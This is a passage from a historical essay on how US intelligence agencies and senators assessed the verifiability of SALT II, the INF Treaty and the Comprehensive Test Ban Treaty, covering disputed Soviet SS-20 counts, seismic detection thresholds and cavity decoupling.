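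This went further than he had been willing to go in April. His claim that cheating could not bring a "substantial strategic advantage" was a judgment about how much cheating matters, which is part of verification. His point about Soviet incentives concerned how likely cheating was, and he applied it to the provisions where detection was least likely. He did not say which provisions these were or how likely he thought detection was. The table of contents of the U.S. Senate hearings lists the letter as concerning the treaty's "verifiability", a word that does not appear in the letter.

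Graybeal gave reasons to think Turner was right about incentives. A cheater would face delays and extra costs, and its weapons would be less reliable if it could not test them properly. A cheater could also never be sure what the Americans could see, so Graybeal wanted US capabilities kept secret. He did not believe Moscow would sign a treaty it planned to break, but he expected it to press the terms to their limit.

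In October, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that analysts could monitor most limits on numbers with high or high-moderate confidence "under current Soviet practices". Limits on the weapons' characteristics were far harder to monitor because this depended on many collection systems working together, but the committee judged that on balance the agencies could monitor most of these with high to moderate confidence. They could monitor some provisions only with low confidence. The committee did not name those provisions in public and urged senators to read the classified report. The confidence ratings did not take military importance into account, so someone with only the public version could not tell whether the low-confidence provisions mattered.

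The committee thought the grades could fall. Besides warning about changed practices, it expected the Soviet Union to exploit every ambiguity in the treaty and to continue nearly all its existing concealment, perhaps adding more. It called parts of the American reconnaissance system "fragile" and wanted more backup, an obvious concern after the loss of the Iranian stations. It also recalled that US analysts had erred in both directions, first believing in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist, and later underestimating how fast the Soviet Union was deploying some weapons. It thought estimates had improved since 1970 as collection and analysis improved.

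The committee still found that SALT II would, on the whole, make Soviet forces easier to monitor than they would be without a treaty. The United States would need to watch Soviet missiles in either case, and without the treaty nothing would stop Moscow from concealing as much as it liked. The treaty's protection had gaps, since it allowed concealment that fell short of "deliberate" and did not specify which collection systems counted as national technical means. It was fairly clear that the United States would learn more with the treaty, but it could still have low confidence in its ability to catch a violation of a particular limit.

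### Opposite conclusions from the same evidence

In *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a statement of 5 October 1979, the White House declared that the committee's findings justified the administration's conclusion that SALT II was "adequately verifiable" and that the Senate could regard the issue of verification as "satisfactorily resolved". It accurately cited the finding that the treaty would improve monitoring and the warning that concealment would be worse without it. It did not mention the low grades, the possible effect of changed practices or the committee's forecast of continued concealment. To conclude from a finding about "most" provisions that the whole treaty was "adequately verifiable", the administration had to assume that the poorly monitored provisions were tolerable, which the committee's public grades could not show.

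Opponents of the treaty focused on the weak points in monitoring. Garn's speech *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, given before Carter signed the treaty, concluded that verification was not possible "at this time". Garn spoke before the October findings, but he sat on the same committee and had received classified briefings on the Iranian posts. The administration was considering U-2 spy planes as a substitute for the posts, but Garn said the aircraft could not carry a large enough antenna. He also pointed out that a former CIA trainee had sold the Soviet Union the manual for one of the most advanced American satellites. Knowing what the satellite could see would make it easier for the Soviets to hide from it.

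Garn's case on SALT I was weaker. He listed the SS-19 and the new silos as violations, although the SS-19 had violated only an American declaration and Washington had accepted that the silos were for launch control. American intelligence had detected both. Garn and the administration disagreed about what the agreement had prohibited, and better monitoring would not have settled that.

He made a stronger point about hidden activity when he observed that "we won't find the good ones". The SALT I record contained only the concealment that the agencies had noticed, so it could not show how much they had missed. But this is true of any monitoring system, even a very good one. No one in the public debate estimated how likely the agencies were to miss a violation of a given size.

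Secrecy made this worse, because neither Garn nor the administration could publish their evidence. Garn told his audience that he could not prove his claims about the Iranian posts without disclosing classified information, and asked them to believe him. Each side also accused the other of leaking. Carter's press secretary said that senators hostile to the treaty had given the New York Times a distorted version of Turner's testimony. Garn complained that the administration had leaked the U-2 plan after briefing him on it in secret.

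### The brigade in Cuba

Turner later blamed the treaty's failure partly on reports of Soviet troops in Cuba, which had nothing to do with missiles. In the spring of 1979 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, ordered a review of all intelligence on the Soviet military in Cuba, and Turner told the agencies to look for anything they had overlooked. In early July the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, found an old conclusion in its files that the Soviet forces there included a unit called a "brigade". On 18 July the Washington Star reported Senator Richard Stone's suggestion that Soviet combat troops might be in Cuba, in breach of the understanding that had ended the 1962 missile crisis.

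In *The stupidity of "intelligence"*, Turner called the handling of the report the most serious intelligence failure of his time as DCI. He considered it much worse than the failure to predict the Shah's fall, reasoning that the United States could have done little to save the Shah. He believed that the public claim about combat troops was untrue and that the agencies had caused the trouble by not sharing information they already had.

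The affair over troops in Cuba gave senators a reason to think that Moscow broke agreements, and so raised their estimate of how likely it was to cheat. SALT II did not limit those troops, and the affair did not change what American satellites could count. But it came only months after the public learned about the loss in Iran, and it made the agencies look careless. They had filed the relevant information and forgotten it, so a senator could reasonably ask what else they had overlooked.

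Turner wrote that the affair "did play a direct part in scuttling" the treaty. His account carries some extra weight because he was blaming agencies he directed, although an intelligence chief may overrate the effect of intelligence on politics. The treaty was already in difficulty over verification, and Glenn had not committed his vote. While the Senate was still held up over Cuba, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to delay the treaty. The Senate never took it up again, so it never voted on whether the treaty was verifiable enough, given mostly good monitoring grades, a few low ones and the gap left by the lost Iranian stations.

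## The INF Treaty: estimating missiles that might be hidden

SALT II would have limited launchers, but the INF Treaty banned the missiles themselves. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987. It gave their countries three years to destroy all the missiles it covered, including those in storage. The most important was the SS-20, a Soviet missile carried on a mobile launcher, with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres. Soviet forces began deploying it in 1977.

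### A ban instead of a ceiling

A ban makes part of monitoring easier. If a treaty allows 100 missiles, an analyst who photographs one learns little, because that missile may be permitted. If the treaty allows none, the same photograph taken after the deadline shows a violation, and so does a test flight. In January 1988 John Adam, an engineering journalist, reported in the Washington Post that specialists thought a ban much easier to verify than a limit on a small remaining force. The CIA filed his article with *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), its deputy director's testimony on monitoring the treaty. It has since released the press clippings in the file but withheld the testimony.

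The harder task was to establish how many missiles each side had at the start. Each government declared its own stock, and inspectors could count the declared missiles and watch their destruction. An undeclared missile would violate the treaty even if it mattered little militarily, and its owner would probably keep it where inspectors had no right to go. Inspectors could make short-notice visits only to sites on agreed lists, which covered 128 Soviet sites and 30 American ones.

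Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, said a week after the signing that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles. The administration did not want such inspections, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right in the United States. Senator Alan Cranston, a Democrat who supported the treaty, used this objection against Jesse Helms, the treaty's main opponent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*, Cranston said that the verification Helms preferred would give the Soviet Union a "free run" of nuclear reactors in Helms's own state, North Carolina.

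The agencies already knew that a total ban raised the question of concealment. Robert Gates had sent the White House an analysis of a broader proposal, the elimination of all ballistic missiles, in *Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates*. His analysts listed the ability to keep or build a covert missile force among the things Soviet planners would weigh.

In November 1987, while negotiators were still working on the inspection rules, the House Intelligence Committee released the results of a three-year study, which the Los Angeles Times summarised in *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*. The committee had "strong confidence" in American monitoring of deployed long-range missiles, even those on mobile launchers, but much less in the monitoring of large inventories of undeployed missiles, which the INF Treaty would cover. It complained that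 the administration had not consulted the intelligence agencies enough, and wanted intrusive verification where satellites were not enough.

Six Republicans on the House committee added that, given the Soviet record of cheating, no agreement Moscow would accept could be verified. Their claim was about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat, so better monitoring could not have answered it. The majority's criticism was more useful to the negotiators because they could still act on it.

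### From factories and launchers to a total

Analysts have two main ways to estimate a stock of missiles that nobody can count directly. They can estimate how many missiles the factory has made and subtract those fired in tests or scrapped. Or they can count the launchers in the field, multiply by the number of missiles they think each one has, and add the number they think are in central storage.

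The first method depends on seeing what a factory produces. Analysts can watch a plant's shipments, but they cannot see inside closed containers. The plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, had assembled SS-20s and by 1988 was making the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty did not cover. According to Helms, the two missiles had nearly identical canisters. Small errors in an estimated production rate also accumulate. An analyst who overestimates output by 20 missiles a year for ten years will overestimate the total by 200.

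The CIA had an estimate of this kind, the *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), which was in DCI William Webster's background material for a closed Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in early February. The agency has withheld the three pages where the estimate should be, but it has released the accompanying note. In the note, Webster's staff told him that the package included an old letter from Helms attacking the CIA's competence, along with the agency's replies, in case he needed them.

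More is public about the second method. *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*, which William Staples circulated in 1988, is a history of the talks by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which then handled such treaties. The agency's staff counted at least 396 SS-20 launchers at operational bases in January 1985, and added that more launchers and missiles could be made available in a crisis. The number of launchers was therefore fairly well known, but the number of missiles per launcher was not, because a mobile launcher can be reloaded after firing and the spare missiles may be stored under a roof.

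The Pentagon had long assumed at least one reload for each launcher. In February 1988, another clipping in the CIA file, from the New York City Tribune, reported that this gave 800 to 900 missiles in the field, with another 200 to 300 in storage. The paper attributed the total of 1,000 to 1,200 to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. At two missiles per launcher, 800 to 900 missiles implies 400 to 450 launchers. The table gives the missile totals for that range of launchers under different assumptions about reloads.

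| Missiles per launcher, including stored ones | 400 launchers | 450 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 600 | 675 |
| 2 | 800 | 900 |
| 2.5 | 1,000 | 1,125 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,250 |

The Soviet Union declared 650 missiles, or about one and a half per launcher. If that was true, many launchers had no reload. Most of the disagreement between the agencies was probably about this ratio, which they could not determine from satellite photographs of launchers.

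The ratio of five came from DIA material that the Tribune described as two separate indications, without saying what they were. Helms also used the ratio, citing a 1976 Boston Globe article. Paul Sarbanes, a Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, looked up the article and told him there was "nothing in it" to that effect. The Los Angeles Times' *It's 'Nit-Picking,' Says Helms to Sarbanes's Jabs in INF Debate* reports that Helms answered that he had other sources, including press reports of US intelligence estimates. The Globe article came out a year before the first deployment, so any ratio it gave could only have described a plan.

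American officials had worried about reloads for years. In August 1983 Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to destroy some of the missiles aimed at Europe. American officials worked out that the Soviet Union would destroy only one missile for each surplus launcher and could go on stockpiling others without limit, and they rejected the offer.

A ban makes uncertainty about the total much more troublesome, because the number of hidden missiles is the total minus the number declared. Any error in the total becomes an equal error in the number hidden. The Soviet Union declared 650 missiles, so if the true total was 700, it was hiding 50. If the total was about a third higher, at 950, it was hiding 300, six times as many.

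### The dispute over 650

In 1987 the CIA and the State Department both thought the Soviet Union had 550 to 600 SS-20s, according to the Tribune. Moscow then embarrassed them by declaring 650, and they raised their estimate to 700. A draft National Intelligence Estimate for 1988 used 950, a figure acceptable to more than half of the analysts, while the DIA held to a higher one.

| Source | SS-20s | Above the declared 650 |
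|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550–600 | None |
| Soviet declaration | 650 | – |
| CIA and State Department, early 1988 | 700 | 50 |
| Draft NIE, majority view | 950 | 300 |
| DIA | 1,000–1,200 | 350–550 |

Apart from the declaration, these figures come from unnamed sources in one newspaper, so they are only approximate. The Los Angeles Times's own sources put the DIA figure at about 1,000 and said the CIA's was closer to the Soviet one. The Tribune misinterpreted the figures when it wrote that the Soviet Union would keep the right to at least 300 missiles, because the treaty banned undeclared missiles along with the rest.

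Helms made the dispute public on 25 January, the first day of the Foreign Relations Committee's hearings. He had an aide carry a document stamped "Top Secret" to the secretary of state, George Shultz. Shultz would not open it on television and asked, "Can I get this document out of my hands?" Helms told the hearing that the document raised questions about Soviet compliance. Time's *INF Faces a Final Hurdle* quoted him as saying, "The Soviets have a plan to cheat and are cheating."

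Both sides then quoted Webster, the DCI. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact* reported that Helms had a letter in which Webster called the allegations "substantially accurate". Sarbanes, apparently reading from the same letter, said Webster had also written that the alleged violations alone were not "a sufficient basis to draw conclusions" about Soviet behaviour. The statements are compatible, because Webster could have confirmed that an estimate existed and still thought it too weak to prove anything. The committee's chairman, Claiborne Pell, arranged to question him in private that Friday.

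Two days after the opening hearing, Helms released a letter to Reagan asking for consideration of the treaty to stop until the agencies resolved the dispute. He feared that the administration would tone down the DIA's draft before publishing a final estimate. He publicly estimated that there were 165 to 300 undeclared missiles. The higher figure is the difference between the total in the draft NIE and the number the Soviets declared. The lower figure, added to the declared number, gives a total of 815, which is about what the Soviets would have had with one reload for each of some 400 launchers.

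The fear of pressure had some basis, although the evidence is thin. The Tribune reported that the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, had met the DIA's director, Leonard Perroots, and asked him to lower his figure. One official said they had ordered him to. Perroots reportedly refused because no new intelligence cast doubt on his figure. The paper named no source and gave two different days for the meeting. If the account is right, his reason was sound, because an estimate's effect on a treaty's chances is not evidence of how many missiles exist.

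The CIA reasonably treated the Soviet declaration as evidence when it raised its estimate from about 575 to 700, but the revised estimate could no longer serve as an independent check on the declaration. Nitze used the estimates as such a check on 28 January. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988), in the Washington Times, quoted him as saying that the Soviet data were "on the whole, within the bounds of our intelligence estimates". Those estimates ranged from about 550 to 1,200, so almost any number Moscow was likely to declare would have fallen within that range.

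The old CIA estimate is weak evidence that the declaration was honest, because the Soviet government declared more missiles than the CIA expected. If it had known the estimate, it could have declared 600 missiles and hidden 50 without contradicting the agency. But it may not have known the estimate, and a country with 950 missiles could also have declared 650.

Helms had a better argument on another point. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act required the agency's director to tell Congress how well each element of a significant arms control proposal could be verified, assuming the other side would try to hide things. No such report on the INF Treaty existed when the hearings began. William Burns, the nominee to run the agency, agreed at his confirmation hearing that the law required one and said work was under way. Helms asked Pell not to finish the committee's work until it arrived. Officials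 could have met that condition in weeks, but they might never have met the one in his letter to Reagan, because the intelligence agencies disagreed about missiles that none of them could see.

### How much a hidden missile would be worth

Supporters of the treaty mostly did not claim the declaration was complete. Caspar Weinberger, who had recently left office as defense secretary, told the senators that he did not know whether the Soviet Union had extra missiles. Nitze said that no verification system could guarantee that none were hidden in so large a country. They argued that hidden missiles would soon lose most of their value.

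Edward Rowny, another of Reagan's arms control advisers, pointed to the treaty's ban on flight tests. He told the Foreign Relations Committee that "without flight tests, the Soviets cannot remain confident" of hidden missiles' safety and reliability "for more than a few years". Missiles deteriorate in storage as their solid fuel cracks and their electronics fail, so armies fire a few each year to check the condition of the rest. If ten test missiles in a row fly successfully, planners can be fairly confident that the stock's failure rate is below 21%, because a stock with that rate would produce ten straight successes only about one time in ten. If they can't fire any, they have only old test results and inspections of the missiles on the ground.

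Nitze added that the Soviet Union could not train crews or maintain bases for a hidden force without the United States noticing. William Colby, a former DCI, took a similar view in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-CIA Chief Hails INF Pact Verification* (1988). He conceded that the Soviet Union could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons", but said, "It is not possible to hide an effective military force."

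The argument about testing seems sound over a decade but weaker for the first years, when hidden missiles would be nearly as good as before the ban. The SS-25 also weakens the argument, because parts of it closely resembled the SS-20 and the Soviet Union could legally keep testing it. Soviet engineers could have learned something from those flights about how shared parts behaved, but not about how particular SS-20s were ageing in storage. The treaty also allowed each side to dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them, which would give it a final check of their reliability. It banned encryption of the data from those launches to prevent either side from testing a new missile while claiming to destroy an old one.

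Colby's distinction also did not account for the number of missiles in dispute. Three hundred hidden SS-20s would carry 900 warheads, more than half the 1,667 Soviet warheads that the Foreign Relations Committee's staff estimated the treaty would take out of front-line service. To use the hidden missiles, the Soviet Union would still need launchers, which the treaty also banned, and crews who had practised.

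Moscow also had a legal alternative to hiding SS-20s, because the treaty let it aim SS-25s at the European targets that SS-20s had covered. Critics took this as proof that the treaty achieved little. Nitze agreed that the treaty allowed it, but thought it generally a waste of expensive long-range missiles. The option still reduced what the Soviet Union could gain by hiding SS-20s, and so probably made cheating less likely.

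### The Intelligence Committee's review

*Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1989) describes how the committee's members and staff reviewed the treaty. They held 15 closed hearings and 17 on-the-record staff briefings, and formally reviewed more than 250 intelligence documents, some several hundred pages long. They also had about 3,000 pages of testimony and roughly 300 written answers to questions. Staff began work during the negotiations, with briefings from the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau, so the committee heard from all the agencies on both sides of the SS-20 dispute.

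Witnesses discussed Soviet reasons for and against cheating, the shortfalls in American intelligence collection, and the risk that Soviet inspectors in the United States would spy. The Defense Department told the committee what levels of cheating it considered militarily significant, but the committee did not publish them. The committee later failed to get the equivalent levels for START from the Joint Chiefs.

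The confidence grades for the INF Treaty, including any for undeclared SS-20s, are missing from the accessible record, although those for SALT II and START are at least partly public. The Intelligence Committee wrote a 350-page classified report and gave the Foreign Relations Committee a set of unclassified "key findings". Its public report, the U.S. Senate's *The INF Treaty Monitoring and Verification Capabilities* (1988), is nine pages long (Senate Report 100-318, 21 April). The Foreign Relations Committee's own report is *The INF Treaty* (1988), Executive Report 100-15. Searches for the text of both reports found only library catalogue entries, and the Intelligence Committee's 1989 account does not repeat the findings. Webster's testimony to the closed hearings and the substance of the CIA's *SSCI Draft Report* (1988), the agency's March response to the committee's draft, are not public.

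The committee said it played a main part in three results. The administration committed to paying for more intelligence collection, enough to monitor the INF Treaty together with possible later agreements. The two governments also clarified which types of missile the treaty's language banned and what inspection rights the Americans had at Votkinsk.

The Votkinsk question arose because the SS-25, which could legally leave the factory, resembled the SS-20. Unless inspectors could examine the SS-25s, the Soviet Union might have shipped SS-20s, or major parts of them, as SS-25s. The treaty let the United States keep 30 inspectors at the factory gate for 13 years to measure and weigh what came out and look inside containers with imaging equipment. Negotiators had already argued about similar hiding places, and two days before the signing they were still disputing whether inspectors could enter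 buildings too small for an SS-20 but large enough for one of its stages. The Soviet side gave way around midnight.

On-site inspection became an issue again in the spring of 1988. David Boren, chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, and William Cohen, its senior Republican, left a closed meeting dissatisfied with the administration's assurances. They said they would ask the Senate's leaders to postpone the floor debate until the dispute was settled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty in Trouble*. Senators and officials then drafted the American negotiating statement together, and the two governments reached agreement in time for Reagan's Moscow summit. The committee reported that inspectors could now examine SS-25s leaving the plant.

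The committee was crediting itself, and its claim is more convincing for inspection rights than for money. An administration plan for ratification, now in the CIA archive, already included a request to Congress for extra monitoring funds. But a speaker on the Senate floor also credited senators with the changes to the treaty, saying that American experts had gone back to the negotiating table "to do the work that had been left undone" (Congressional Record, 6 June 1988).

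None of the three results could establish how many SS-20s the Soviet Union had in 1987. Inspectors at Votkinsk could stop new missiles from leaving the factory unnoticed, and clearer definitions made it easier to prove a violation once someone had found it. Neither would help to find a missile that had left years earlier. More intelligence collection might help, if analysts knew roughly where to look.

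### The Senate declines to wait for a number

The Foreign Relations Committee voted 17–2 for the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Today Will Urge Senate OK of INF Treaty*, the committee's report said the critics' most serious worry, that satellites could easily miss significant violations, was "probably" unfounded.

On 23 May, during the floor debate, Helms proposed an amendment to keep the United States from completing ratification until the president certified that the Soviet count of SS-20s was accurate. Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*, an entry in a database of congressional votes, records that the Senate set the amendment aside by 81–13. If it had passed, Reagan would have had to vouch for a figure that one of his agencies thought was several hundred missiles too low.

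Two days later Helms offered an amendment to allow withdrawal if either side had given false or misleading information. It lost 9–89. It was the tenth failed attempt to change the treaty's text, and none had won more than 26 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. The treaty already let either country leave on six months' notice if it judged that its supreme interests were at stake, so a president who found a large hidden stock could have withdrawn without the amendment. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. Three years later the two countries had finished destroying the missiles it banned, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

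## The test ban treaty: explosions too small to identify

The smallest possible breach of the INF Treaty was one hidden missile. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions, which have no minimum size, so any monitoring system will miss those below some size. The intelligence agencies had to estimate that size, and senators had to decide whether smaller explosions mattered.

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki yielded 15 to 20 kilotons (thousands of tons). The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations, and the United States also runs its own detection network. Explosions in the air, the oceans or space are fairly easy to detect, so most of the argument is about underground tests.

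### From a signal to a finding

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth that seismometers can record, sometimes thousands of kilometres away. Analysts have to detect the waves, work out where they came from, and identify what caused them. Each step usually needs a stronger signal than the one before.

To detect an explosion, a station must pick out its waves from the background shaking of the ground, which varies by place and day. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first thermonuclear weapons, testified on 7 October 1999 that the international network would have a good chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2000). He also said that on 23 September 1999 the ground in Scandinavia had been so quiet that instruments there could have detected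 an explosion of about one ton at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site.

Analysts locate an event by comparing when its waves reached different stations, so a signal that only one sensitive station picks up may be hard to locate. Location matters because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 18 kilometres in radius.

To identify an explosion, analysts first have to rule out an earthquake. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) explains that an explosion pushes outward and produces strong pressure waves that begin abruptly. In an earthquake, two sides of a fault slide past each other and produce strong shear waves. Depth also helps, since an event more than ten kilometres down cannot be an explosion. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so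 analysts using a network that detects weaker signals have many more events to sort.

Analysts then have to show that the explosion was nuclear, and seismic waves are little help when it was small. Garwin said it was impossible to tell 200 pounds of ordinary explosive from the same amount with one extra pound of nuclear yield. Radioactive gas is better evidence, but it may take weeks to reach a station, and deep burial or sealing may keep it underground.

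North Korea's first test, in 2006, shows the whole monitoring process working when a country does not try to hide the explosion. The United States put the yield at less than a kiloton. A station in South America recorded the seismic waves, analysts narrowed the location to well under 1,000 square kilometres, and the signal's abrupt start and weak shear waves pointed to an explosion. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada collected traces of radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test.

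### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists measure the strength of these waves as a magnitude, on a scale where one whole unit means waves ten times as large. In 1992 Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine published a relation between magnitude and yield for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a one-kiloton explosion there has a magnitude of 4.45. Analysts can also use the relation to calculate yield from magnitude. If a network can reliably detect magnitude 3.5, subtracting 4.45 gives −0.95, and dividing by 0.75 gives about −1.27. Ten to the power −1.27 is 0.054, so the smallest explosion the network can reliably detect is about 0.054 kilotons, or 54 tons.

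This is only approximate, because the relation rests mostly on explosions far larger than a kiloton. But it agrees with a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that put the detection threshold for most of Europe, Asia and North Africa at 30 to 60 tons in hard rock.

An error of only 0.2 in an explosion's seismic magnitude makes the estimated yield wrong by a factor of about 1.8. An explosion in soft rock can also have ten or more times the yield of one in hard rock and produce the same signal. A government planning a secret test can learn this from published research.

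### Muffling an explosion

The best-known way to hide a test is decoupling, which means setting it off in a large underground cavity. An explosive packed tightly into rock melts and crushes the rock around it and permanently pushes the rock farther out, sending out strong seismic waves. In a cavity, the hot gas expands before it presses on the walls, so its pressure is lower. If the pressure stays low enough for the rock to spring back, much less of the energy goes into seismic waves.

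In 1966 American scientists exploded a 380-ton device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal looked like that of an explosion of about five tons, one-seventieth the size. The same reduction would make a one-kiloton test look like a 14-ton one, well below the Academy's figure of 30 to 60 tons.

The cavity is hard to dig because the volume needed grows in proportion to the yield. A three-kiloton test needs a cavity about 74 metres across, which requires removing some 160 times as much rock as the shaft for an ordinary test of that size. Critics of the treaty replied that a government could hide the digging. Iran has experience of drilling for oil and many salt domes, in which engineers could dissolve a cavity with water. Larry Turnbull of the CIA judged cavity tests "credible" as a method of evasion, and thought they would cost little compared with making the material for a bomb.

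The Academy's panel was more sceptical. It listed ten difficulties for the evader, including digging in secret, predicting the signal, keeping the yield from exceeding the plan and containing the radioactive gas. It concluded that a cavity test "cannot be reliably hidden" above one or two kilotons. Multiplying its seismic threshold by 70 gives a higher limit of two to four kilotons. The panel probably set its limit lower because an evader must also avoid detection by means other than seismometers.

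Russia and China also have rock that is already broken around their old test sites. This rock absorbs energy, and American experiments with 100 tons of chemical explosive in Kazakhstan confirmed that it weakens the signal. Supporters of the treaty answered that the effect depends on exactly how the rock has fractured, which a tester would find very hard to determine. A tester who misjudges this may find out only when other countries detect the test.

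### The 150-kiloton precedent

The Senate had dealt with an easier version of the problem in 1990. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, and a companion treaty applied the limit to explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Explosions near the limit were easy to detect, but American analysts could not measure them accurately enough to tell whether the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit.

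Much of the difficulty came from geology. For the American test site in Nevada, J. R. Murphy published a different relation in 1981, with 3.92 instead of 4.45 and 0.81 instead of 0.75. By the first relation, a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada relation to that magnitude would estimate about 470 kilotons and report a large violation. American analysts corrected for the difference between the sites, but specialists argued for years about how large the correction should be.

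As American scientists learned more about the rock under the Soviet test sites, they lowered their estimates of the size of past tests. The two governments also agreed on new verification rules in 1990. Each side could send inspectors to the other's planned tests above 35 kilotons, and could measure the shock wave close to the explosion for those above 50 kilotons.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (1990) concluded that American capabilities and the new rules were sufficient to monitor the 150-kiloton limit. It conceded that the Soviet Union could slightly exceed the limit without American analysts being certain, but hiding a significant excess would take a long, expensive and risky effort. Witnesses described one such effort, a 300-kiloton explosion in a cavity that would make it look like 35 kilotons.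 The cavity would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take years to dig.

The committee could not determine whether the Soviet Union had complied in the past. It ruled out major violations, but the evidence was consistent with either full compliance or a few minor breaches. It thought this uncertainty was reason enough to have negotiated stronger rules.

The agencies had time to prepare for this review, because the committee had asked for an agreed assessment in September 1988. They produced an analysis in 1989 and an NIE in July 1990. The committee also asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs what level of evasion would matter militarily, and the energy secretary what such evasion would require. Boren (1990) said in a floor statement, *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance*, that this made the estimate "directly relevant to the policymaker".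 The Senate approved both treaties that year.

John Glenn supported the findings and proposed a gradual route to a full ban. The two countries would first lower the limit to about 15 kilotons, then in stages to one kiloton, and would show at each stage that they could monitor the next. The treaty that Clinton signed skipped these stages and banned all nuclear explosions.

### Why a zero limit leaves a gap

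Under the threshold treaty, a violation too small for analysts to be sure of exceeded the limit by only a small proportion. A Soviet test of 160 kilotons instead of 150 would have taught the designers little extra. Under a total ban, any nuclear explosion is a complete breach, and the network will probably miss those below its detection threshold. Better instruments can lower that threshold but cannot bring it to zero.

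Some experiments fall far below any threshold. The United States conducted dozens of "hydronuclear" tests, each with a planned nuclear yield of less than four pounds of TNT. Most of the energy in such a test can come from the ordinary explosive that compresses the nuclear material.

The nuclear powers also disagreed about what zero yield meant. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, testified in 1999 that Russia had committed to a ban on any nuclear yield, and that the negotiating record proved it. Senator Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, cited a Russian deputy minister who had publicly said that Russia would continue hydronuclear tests and did not regard them as banned. In 2007 the State Department wrote that it knew of no international agreement on what "zero" yield meant, and that each party had to decide for itself. Even perfect evidence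 of a tiny test might therefore start an argument like the one over the SS-19, about what the other side had promised.

### October 1999

In July 1997 the intelligence agencies had completed an NIE on monitoring the treaty over the next ten years. It remained classified, but Shelby described it at the Foreign Relations Committee's hearing on 7 October 1999. He said it was "not encouraging" about monitoring and identified credible ways to evade detection. He also said the agencies would have to re-examine some of its assumptions because of newer information, and that the result seemed certain to be "even more pessimistic".

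Part of that information had reached the press a few days earlier. On 4 October, *Data From Russian Tests Unclear to CIA*, in the Los Angeles Times, summarised a Washington Post report that the CIA could not monitor low-level Russian tests accurately enough to ensure compliance. American instruments had detected two Russian tests in the Arctic in September, but the data could not show whether they were nuclear. Russian officials said the explosives were conventional.

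In both events, the network detected and located a signal but did not identify its source. Garwin's figure of one ton at Novaya Zemlya refers only to detection, so it does not resolve the CIA's problem. A sensitive network in a quiet region may even produce more cases like these, because it detects explosions too small to classify.

Senator John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told the Senate on 6 October 1999 about a closed hearing with specialists from the CIA and the weapons laboratories. He said much of their information was new, from the past 18 months, and covered subjects including Russian weapons and the American ability to verify the treaty (Congressional Record, 1999). The agencies had decided on their own initiative to update the 1997 estimate and expected to finish late that year or early the next, but the Senate was due to vote within a week.

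Warner also reported that the defense secretary, William Cohen, had confirmed that the United States would be unable to detect low-yield tests. Cohen himself made the narrower claim that the United States would not detect every test a country tried to hide, and said that "from a national security perspective, we do not need to".

*Testimony of Senators Robert Kerrey (D-NE), Carl Levin (D-MI), Richard Shelby (R-AL)* (Kerrey, Levin and colleagues, 1999) records the disagreement at the hearing on 7 October. Shelby said he was not confident that the United States could detect "any and all nuclear explosions prohibited under the treaty". Bob Kerrey, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, answered that no treaty could meet such a standard. He argued that the United States could detect any test that threatened its nuclear deterrent, and that nothing would ever catch a country "cheating at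 the margins".

Shelby and Kerrey had both heard the agencies' testimony that week, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Shelby relied on the senior arms control analyst, and Kerrey relied on the deputy DCI, General John Gordon. Each spoke only for himself, because the committee had held a single two-hour hearing and written no report. By 1990, the committee had worked for two years on a treaty that was easier to monitor.

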